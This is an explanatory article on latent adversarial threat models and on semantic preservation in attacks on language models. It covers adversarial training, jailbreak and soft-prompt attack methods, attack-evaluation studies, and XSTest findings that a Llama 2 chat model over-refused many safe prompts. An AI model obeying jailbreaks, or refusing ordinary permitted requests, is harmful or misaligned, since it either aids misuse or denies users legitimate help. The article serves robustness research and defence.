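# Semantic preservation and latent adversarial threat models for language model safety

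## What is a latent adversarial threat model, and what would it mean for one to preserve meaning?

A latent adversarial threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker who alters a language model's internal vectors, rather than only typing text as an ordinary attacker does. The attacker adds numbers to the vectors that the model computes while processing text, within some limit on the size of the addition. Safety researchers use such attacks to train and test models, although most people who misuse a chatbot cannot access its internal vectors. The limit comes from image research, where researchers assumed that a small enough change to the pixels would leave a picture showing the same thing. It is less clear whether a small enough change inside a language model preserves the meaning of a request, and the answer depends partly on what counts as the same meaning and on what the attack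 is for.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It stores a vector, called a token embedding, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of these vectors as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

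The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, as in the update equation that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives:

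$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

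In this structure, a latent perturbation is one more vector, usually written δ, added to the same sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that each attention block reads from the current position and all earlier ones. A change to one early token's vector can therefore affect every token after it.

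### Threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. The standard case is an image with altered pixels that looks normal to a person but fools a classifier. For chat models, the best-known case is the jailbreak, a text prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) lists jailbreaks that use persuasive text, low-resource languages, encoded prompts, unintelligible strings and ASCII art, among others.

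A claim that a model resists attacks must specify which attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and warn that without one a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks in much the same way. For latent attacks, it is useful to specify the attacker's goal, access and budget. The goal might be to obtain bomb-making instructions. The access is the ability to read and change activations, and usually to compute which changes would do the most damage. The budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ.

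An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, means little without these details. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models at all. A 60% success rate for latent attacks at some ε and a 60% success rate for typed jailbreaks measure different things. Typed jailbreaks have no ε. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) observes that attackers of language models may change the input as much as they like, provided the result is still text.

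### The min-max objective

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to respond correctly anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a contest between a minimum and a maximum. To compare the input version with the latent one, it helps to split the model into two functions, as Casper and colleagues do: $f$ turns the input $x$ into activations, and $g$ turns activations into an output. With a perturbation of the input, the objective is

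$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

and with a latent perturbation it is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct response and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the output gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the δ within budget that increases the loss the most. The trainer then chooses parameters that keep the loss low under that attack, which is the outer minimum. The two lines differ only in where δ appears.

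The first line works literally for images, since one can add a small number to a pixel but not to a word. For text, the earliest point where such an addition makes sense is the token embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains against perturbations there, while latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations deeper in the model.

The attacker may also have a more specific goal than high loss. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a version they call targeted, which pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, while the trainer adjusts the model to refuse under that same δ.

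Attackers usually find δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker takes a step in the direction that does the most damage, shrinks δ if it has left the ε-ball (the set of all points within distance ε of the original), and repeats. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and ε = 1. The first step gives δ = (1.2, 0.9), whose Euclidean length is √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5, which exceeds ε. Projection keeps the direction and cuts the length to 1 by dividing both numbers by 1.5, which gives δ = (0.8, 0.6). The perturbed activation is (2.8, 1.6).

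If the next step adds (0, 0.6), the perturbation becomes (0.8, 1.2), with a length of about 1.44, and projection returns it to roughly (0.55, 0.83). Its length is 1 again but its direction has changed, so the attack has moved along the edge of the ball to a more damaging point. The result of projection depends on how length is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which is common in image work and limits each number separately, the first step would have become (1, 0.9).

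Real activations have far more entries. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a perturbation of length 1 could change every entry by 1/64 or just one entry by 1. Projection treats these perturbations the same way because it depends only on their length.

Meaning enters the formulas only through the symbol $y$, which stays the same whichever δ in the ball the attacker chooses. The objective therefore rests on the assumption that the same response is correct at every point in the ball. Carlini and colleagues make this assumption explicit for classifiers by stating that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the input's true class.

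### Three senses of semantic preservation

When researchers require an attack to "preserve semantics", they can mean at least three things.

A perturbation can preserve meaning in the sense that the correct response stays the same. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on machine translation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, and argued that a changed output reveals a fault only if the output should not have changed. Without that condition, "he's very friendly" would pass as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial", and translating it correctly would count as a failure. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that do part of their reasoning in hidden states instead of words. It requires perturbations to preserve both the answer and the process that leads to it.

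Another is that the new text is a paraphrase of the old one. Michel and colleagues proposed that human judges rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meanings) to 5 (essentially equal meanings, with both sentences well-formed). A paraphrase usually has the same correct response as the original, but not always. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep a passage's meaning but change its correct label.

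In the remaining sense, which is the closest to safety work, a prompt preserves meaning if it still asks for the same thing. *DARWIN* (2026), a system for generating and blocking jailbreaks, uses a language model to judge whether a disguised prompt retains "the same underlying objective and requested assistance" as the harmful original. A prompt fails if it merely shares keywords with the original, asks how to prevent the harm, asks about the topic in general, or preserves only part of the request.

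Two phrases from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) illustrate the differences. *XSTest* contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It creates the unsafe prompts through minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". We can start with "How do I kill a person?", where refusal is the correct response, and change it in four ways.

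| Changed prompt | Is refusal still correct? | Is it a paraphrase? | Is it the same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is a way to end somebody's life?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A page of fiction whose hero needs a method that really works | Yes | No | Yes |
| "How do I rob a bank?" | Yes | No | No |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | No | No | No |

The page of fiction is a typical jailbreak. A rule that admitted only paraphrases would exclude it, along with many other attacks that safety training exists to stop. The bank robbery example shows a weakness in the correct-response test, because refusal is a coarse label that unrelated requests share. Labels for harmless requests can be finer. "How do I kill a Java process?" and the Python question both deserve help, but they need different answers. Anyone who applies this test has to say whether "response" means the decision to help or the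 content of the answer.

The Python question is the closest of the four in wording and the only one for which refusal is wrong. Röttger and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 chat model of 2023, with its original system prompt, often made this kind of mistake, fully refusing 38% of their safe prompts and partly refusing another 21.6%. They attribute such over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words.

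A latent attack complicates this further because it leaves the text unchanged. The prompt still reads "How do I kill a person?", so an attack on its activations automatically passes all three tests when they are applied to the prompt. But the later layers receive $f(x)+\delta$, and nothing guarantees that this vector still carries the prompt's request. Suppose that some $\delta$ moved the activations to roughly where the Python question would have put them. Instructions for stopping a program would then be a sensible output, and training the model to refuse at that point would train it to over-refuse. We would need measurements to tell whether perturbations within the usual budgets do anything like this.

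One way to check whether an attack preserved the meaning of a request is to see whether the output still addresses it. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a prompt about physical assault that drew a harmful response about "assault on the internet". Earlier evaluations would have scored this as a success, but the paper counts it as a failed jailbreak because the response does not address the original request. The same standard could apply to a model under latent attack.

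### Three uses of a latent attack

How much it matters that a latent attack preserves meaning depends on the attack's purpose. Researchers have used latent attacks to represent a real attacker with access to activations, to stand in for unknown text attacks during training, and to stress-test finished models. Each purpose requires a different kind of perturbation budget.

A real attacker can edit a model's activations if its developer has published the weights, because anyone can then download the model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They left the embeddings of the harmful instruction unchanged, appended vectors after it, and adjusted those vectors until the model began to comply. They set no limit on the size of the vectors because they wanted to test the worst case. They optimised a separate attack for each request and counted it as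 a success if any step of the optimisation produced a harmful answer. The attacks succeeded on every request for three of four models. On the fourth, Vicuna, they succeeded on 99.4% of requests with a single appended token.

Such an attacker needs a usable answer and has no reason to keep a perturbation within ε. Carlini and colleagues give a parallel from malware detection, where the attacker may change a program by any amount as long as it evades the detector and still does its damage.

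In training, Casper and colleagues use latent attacks to help models withstand jailbreaks and other failures that nobody has found yet. They say explicitly that the threat they consider is not an attacker with access to the latent space. Searching all possible text for these failures is infeasible because there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Casper and colleagues hypothesize that failures which are hard to trigger with text may be easier to trigger through the latent space. Some of the states that a latent attack reaches may not correspond to any input, which they see as potentially useful because it might make up for the attacks that developers fail to find.

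The training budget ε should therefore make the ball large enough to include the changes that unknown jailbreaks make to the activations, but small enough that $y$ is still the correct response everywhere inside it. No single value of ε is guaranteed to meet both requirements. In practice ε has to be tuned, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) lists it as one of two settings specific to a latent adversary, along with the choice of layers to perturb.

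In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared the stress test to the factor of safety in construction, where a building might have to bear five times its maximum expected load. Che and colleagues apply the same principle to language models. They run latent attacks, and attacks that alter the weights, both to measure how vulnerable a model is to people who tamper with it and to learn about text attacks that the testers have not tried. Only the second use is a stress test in Casper's sense, since the first measures a threat from real attackers.

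For that second question, the perturbation need not be something a user could carry out, but it must be at least as severe as the text attacks of interest. The comparison with buildings is weaker here. The test load and the expected load on a floor are both weights, so "five times" has a definite meaning, but the length of δ and the force of a jailbreak have no obvious common unit. The perturbation can also be too large, because if ε is so large that every model fails, the test no longer distinguishes a robust model from a fragile one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note that attackers without constraints can typically get past any defence, which makes such attacks more useful for checking the evaluation than as realistic threats.

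## Where did the ε-ball come from, and what happened when it was carried over to text?

The ε-ball comes from research on image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of pictures that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier mislabelled the changed pictures, even though they looked the same to a person. In the standard example, retold in *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), a classifier confidently labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds imperceptible noise.

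Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then turned the observation into a measurement by choosing a norm and a radius and counting how often a classifier made errors within that radius. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that the three intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 paper, so this is close to a first-hand account.

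### What the ball was for

If a test picture shows a horse, and no change smaller than ε can turn a horse into anything else, then every picture in the ball also shows a horse and can be labeled without anyone looking at it. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. It justifies holding $y$ fixed in the min-max objective while δ varies, and it lets a computer search any number of altered pictures for classification errors.

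The usual budget for small colour images is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and an attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 128 can end up anywhere between 120 and 136. The result usually looks like the original, with at most some faint grain in the flat areas. However, the attacker may change every number at once, and an image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them.

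A shared budget also made defences comparable. Classifiers can label nearly 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Under attack at 8/255, the best published accuracy was about 71% until Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 74%. These two results can be compared only because both models faced the same attacks at the same budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that the ball made quantitative comparison possible, and that robustness inside it is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

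Even then, a score depended on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Finding the worst point in a ball is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use approximate attacks, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported.

### Attackers with no reason to be subtle

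Well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test example and may change it by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would actually attack a system this way. They set out five possible constraints on an attacker and looked for a real system that matches each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
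| A given input with changes that no person could detect | No compelling case found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and security guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
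| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Defence papers often justified the small budget with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both are easier and require no knowledge of machine learning.

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that ℓp distance is a poor proxy for what people see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change under any ℓp norm. To show how this affects defences, they tested the strongest one then available for MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained this model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. When Gilmer and colleagues left the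 digit alone and changed the background as much as they liked, the model failed every time, although a person could still read the digits. Drawing one line across the picture at a random angle also made the model fail, after a median of six tries.

Goodfellow dissented in part from his co-authors. In notes within the paper, he defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may matter for security later, even if the ε-ball describes few real attackers. He also argues that developers should decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness by estimating how often attackers will appear. Results he had published with Kannan and Kurakin imply that one defence is worth using only if attackers are present more than 7.1% of the time.

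### Small changes that alter the label

The criticism so far is that the ball leaves out attacks that matter, but it can also include too much. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images inside the ball that people would label differently from the original. A model that gives such an image the original label is wrong, but the usual robustness score counts it as right.

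They worked with MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within the budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit. At a budget of 0.3, the program's edits changed the label of 21% of its digits, and the hand edits changed the label of 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

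One model came with a proof that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but it matched the labels people gave those altered digits only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some alterations within the ball had changed which label was right.

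Ordinary adversarial training had a similar side effect. On the digits whose label had changed at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained against changes of 0.3 never did. The comparison uses about twenty digits, but every robust model in the study did worse than the undefended one. A chat model that refuses the question about killing a Python process would be making the same kind of error, because it would have learned to keep its response fixed when the correct response had changed.

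Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between distance and meaning. They define the smallest change that gives a picture $x$ a different true label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the label people would give, $y$ is the original label, and ⊥ stands for pictures nobody could label. If ε is smaller than ε\*, the ball omits large but harmless changes, such as moving the digit sideways, and the model may still fail on those. If ε is larger than ε\*, the ball includes changes that turn a 3 into a 5, and the model learns during training to ignore them.

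To avoid this dilemma, a distance would have to place every picture with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any picture with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The budgets in this experiment were very large. A change of 0.4 is 102 levels out of 255, almost thirteen times the usual limit of 8/255 for colour pictures. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings on photographs that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain. Both changes are larger than 8/255, which still seemed safe.

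Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem at 8/255. They trained classifiers of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted curves to predict how robustness grows with model size, data and picture quality. Predicted robustness levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

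To understand the plateau, they had people label the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked pictures also levels off near 90%, because about 10% of the pictures no longer fit their original label. One originally showed a horse, but people disagreed with that label after the attack. If all of these pictures fall within the 26% that the best model got wrong, nearly two in five of its apparent errors were faults of the benchmark. The study was small, so that share is a rough estimate.

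Whether an attack preserves a picture's label depends on the network under attack as well as the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that adversarial pictures fool people more easily when the attacked network has been made robust. A plausible reason is that noise no longer works on such a network, so the attacker has to change what the picture shows. A budget that preserved labels in attacks on the weak classifiers of 2014 may therefore not preserve them in attacks on strong ones.

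### From pixels to words

Every edit to a sentence is visible, because it changes at least one character. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) sorts the substitutes for invisibility that researchers adopted into two kinds: visual imperceptibility, where an attack uses misspellings that a reader would hardly notice, and semantic imperceptibility, where it changes the words but tries to keep the meaning.

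With both kinds, similarity to the original is a less reliable sign that the label is unchanged than it is with images. Xu and colleagues explain that a picture that looks like the original almost always keeps its label, whereas adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving it looking much the same. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* found that few of the attacks it reviewed were designed to keep the correct output unchanged.

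Some early attacks kept the image method almost intact. They added noise to the word embeddings in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, then replaced each altered vector with the nearest real word. Xu and colleagues tested several of these attacks on classifiers that sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Strengthening the simplest attack lowered one classifier's accuracy from 93% to 73%, but it also reduced the word overlap with the original reviews from 35 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the output was mostly incoherent. TextFooler, an attack that swaps whole words, kept an overlap of 88 at about the same accuracy.

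TextFooler ranks the words in a sentence by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's score. Starting from the top of the ranking, it replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word and lie near it in an embedding space built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. The new sentence must also be similar to the old one as measured by a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a single vector.

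These filters measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. As Morris and colleagues show in an appendix, for vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 this is distance in another form:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

A minimum cosine of 0.5, TextFooler's setting for swapped words, allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows about 0.45. Text researchers had therefore drawn a new ε-ball in an encoder's embedding space, with its radius set by the cosine cut-off. Several groups asked people whether sentences inside this ball still meant the same thing.

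### What people made of the altered sentences

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, on film and restaurant reviews. For each attack on each dataset, they took 100 examples that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each from crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the original and altered passages and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

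In one of the failures, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, but a human reader's judgment might have changed too.

They then raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the levels at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, attack success fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

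Nearly all of the fall in attack success came from the limits on meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed the grammar checker, success rose by at most about two percentage points, but when they removed the limit on word similarity, it returned to between 53% and 87%. A more thorough search for synonyms barely helped, raising success on one dataset from 10.6% to 12.0%. Most of these classifiers' apparent fragility came from a loose definition of "same meaning". The result applies only to synonym swaps, and they leave open how well the classifiers would withstand freer paraphrases.

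The ratings are noisy, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the same point on the scale for a given pair. The wording of the question also mattered, because people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Earlier studies often asked about similarity, so they may have overestimated how well the attacks preserved meaning.

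Xu and colleagues instead asked people for the label itself. They compared six attacks automatically and submitted the best three to crowdworkers, with 50 examples for each attack and strength. Workers had to score at least 80% on a ten-question quiz. They judged whether the new text was a good paraphrase, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. All the attacks sacrificed some of the original sentiment to succeed, so Xu and colleagues write that the methods "in a way 'cheat'" by reversing the review's sentiment. But for TextFooler and HotFlip, another word-swapping attack, agreement with the original sentiment rose as the attacks got stronger.

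*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) measured how many successful attacks preserved meaning according to human raters. Five annotators, all native English speakers or certified at the highest level, rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 4. A pair counted as similar if its average rating was at least 2.5, the midpoint, a more lenient threshold than Morris and colleagues used. The table gives the results for TextFooler with a common sentence encoder. The last column is calculated from the other two.

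| Texts under attack | Attack success as usually reported | Success with meaning preserved | Share of "successes" that changed the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 73% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 61% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 57% |
| Restaurant reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 92% |

The paper reports an invalid share of "up to 70%", but its own figures for restaurant reviews are higher. The human estimates are based on 100 examples per row.

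Herel and colleagues blame the encoders. The commonly used one gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. It was trained largely to predict text from its context, and opposites appear in the same contexts, so their vectors end up close together. Herel and colleagues proposed an encoder that averages the internal vectors of seven classifiers, each trained on labelled data such as restaurant reviews or emotions. This encoder gave the same two sentences a similarity of 0.63. With it, the rate of attacks that succeeded while preserving meaning rose on all four datasets, reaching 61.4% on film reviews and 36.7% on restaurant reviews.

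Even so, more than half of the successful attacks on restaurant reviews changed the meaning. Herel and colleagues wanted a distance consistent with labels, so they built it from classifiers that had already learned labels. This fits what Tramèr and colleagues had proved for images.

This work attacked classifiers with a handful of possible outputs, mostly from 2018 to 2020, so its numbers are weak evidence of how today's chat models respond to rewording. Its method of testing a distance by asking people about the sentences within it still applies.

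### Do text attacks need to be subtle?

If most text attacks failed to preserve meaning, one response was to tighten the filters. Another was to question the requirement, as Chen and colleagues (2022) did in the title of their paper, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*

The spammers whom Gilmer and colleagues describe write whatever gets past the filter and still sells the product, even if the spelling is clumsy. They do not start from somebody else's harmless email and change it as little as possible. Morris and colleagues add the case of a person who shares pirated documents. The readers know that the file has been altered and do not mind, as long as they can read it.

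This is an argument against requiring imperceptibility, but it does not justify every change. Someone who gets an insult past a hate speech filter by turning it into a compliment has achieved nothing. The attacker has to keep the payload, such as the threat in a threatening message, but can discard the wording, the grammar and any resemblance to an earlier text. The human studies did not fully separate the payload from these other properties.

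The case for strict preservation is stronger when a researcher wants to find flaws in a classifier, because an example with the wrong label is useless as evidence and may be harmful as training data. Morris and colleagues trained a film review classifier on examples from each version of TextFooler. The original produced 7,382 examples, which slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the strict version produced only 825, which slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

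### Jailbreaks without a budget

Jailbreak research dropped the input budget almost entirely, for reasons Rando and colleagues explain. A classifier is supposed to give different answers to different inputs, so an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog hasn't exposed a flaw. Researchers therefore needed a rule to ensure that an altered picture of a cat still showed a cat. Safety training, by contrast, aims for a model that never produces harmful content, whatever the input. If a prompt gets bomb-making instructions out of a model, its distance from an earlier prompt doesn't matter, and often no earlier prompt exists.

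As a result, the attacks became more varied, from role-play to very long inputs that bury the request. Attackers with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it, because they no longer need to preserve its general abilities.

This freedom made robustness harder to measure. Without a common budget, researchers cannot rank two defences as they could on CIFAR-10. Gradient methods, which reliably found the worst point for images, work poorly on discrete text, and as of early 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did. Deciding whether an attack succeeded is also harder, because another language model usually has to judge whether the output is harmful.

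Some limit on the input is still necessary. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model may comply, but the attacker already had the passage. The rule that harmful output is always wrong also leaves out part of what developers want, since a model that refuses everything satisfies it. Any test of a defence must therefore include harmless requests, and the correct response to those again depends on the input.

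Rando and colleagues report the more optimistic view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour, whereas a classifier has to be right about everything. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding look for well-defined subproblems, as the ε-ball once was. They list latent adversarial training among the ad hoc defences whose security nobody can analyse formally, though it might seem to be such a subproblem because it brings back a numerical budget inside the model.

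### Meaning as a yes-or-no check

The requirement that attacks preserve meaning returned in work on hallucinations, where the correct answer does depend on the question. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an ordinary rewording can make a language model give a false answer. If an attack changes "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" to "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?", the correct answer changes too, so a new answer from the model is not an error. The two questions differ by one character, and a similarity score would rate them as close. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is worded quite differently from the original but has the same answer.

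Liang and colleagues therefore replaced the distance with a checker, a language model that compares the new question $x$ with the original $x_0$ and returns 1 or 0. It returns 1 only if all five of these conditions hold:

- each question logically implies the other;
- the new question adds no information beyond the original and its answer options;
- it omits nothing essential;
- it preserves the original's meaning;
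- it has the same correct answer.

The attack then solves

$$\max_x \; \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SE}(x, x_0) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; x \in \mathcal{X}$$

where $y^*$ is a chosen wrong answer, SE is the checker's verdict, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of fluent prompts, meaning in practice any prompt that a second language model proposes. In each round this second model rewrites the current best questions. The attack keeps the versions that make the wrong answer more likely, discards any that the checker rejects, and starts again from the survivors. Nothing in the procedure corresponds to ε.

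They tested SECA on 347 multiple-choice questions from 16 subjects, selected because every target model had ranked the correct option first. An attack counted as successful if, in at least one of 30 trials, the model chose a wrong option and backed it with a false or unfaithful explanation. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the success rate rose from 10% with the original wording to 37% with SECA's. For Llama-3-3B, it rose from 48% to 80%. A well-known jailbreak method that appends gibberish succeeded less often than the original questions, and the checker rejected 96% to 98% of its prompts.

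The paper reports almost no equivalence errors for SECA, but the checker that measured them had also filtered the prompts. In a comparison with two human annotators, the checker accepted every pair that either annotator considered equivalent, but one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%. If a similar share of SECA's final prompts are not equivalent to the originals, some of its successes come from changed questions rather than hallucinations, though that share would be much smaller than the one Herel and colleagues found for TextFooler.

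The checker works only because each candidate is text that a model or a person can read. A perturbed activation comes with no text, and latent attacks have gone back to limiting the size of the perturbation.

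## How do latent training methods choose their budgets?

Developers of latent training mostly choose ε by trying several values and keeping one that makes the model robust with an acceptable loss of usefulness, or they reuse a value from earlier work. The table compares five methods. The first two are the untargeted LAT of Casper and colleagues and the targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues. CAT comes from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024). In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) retrained LAT to compare it with their own defence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* applies LAT to 66 personality statements, such as "I insult people". The attack pushes the model to agree with each statement, and the training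 teaches it to disagree.

| Method | Where the attacker adds δ | Limit ε | Limit applies to | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | One early layer: 3 of 24 in a text classifier, 4 of 32 in Llama 2 | Many values, none printed | Unclear | No single choice |
| Targeted LAT | Layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, or 4, 12, 20 and 28 | One per layer, none printed | Unclear | Trial of several values |
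| CAT | Token embeddings | 0.05 to 0.3 of the average embedding length | Each token | Scaling to embeddings, then a trade-off |
| LAT replication | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 | Unclear | None |
| Personality-trait training | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 6 | Unclear | Robustness improves little beyond 1 |

All five methods limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of δ. Casper and colleagues write their limit for a general ℓp norm, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe that limit as ℓ2.

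### Sweeps over ε

Casper and colleagues trained many copies of each model with different values of ε, so they did not have to settle on one. They tested each copy at several points during training, plotted performance on ordinary data against robustness, and then compared methods by their Pareto frontiers, the results that no other result beats on both measures. The paper does not include the values of ε, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge in its limitations section that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose "in a principled way".

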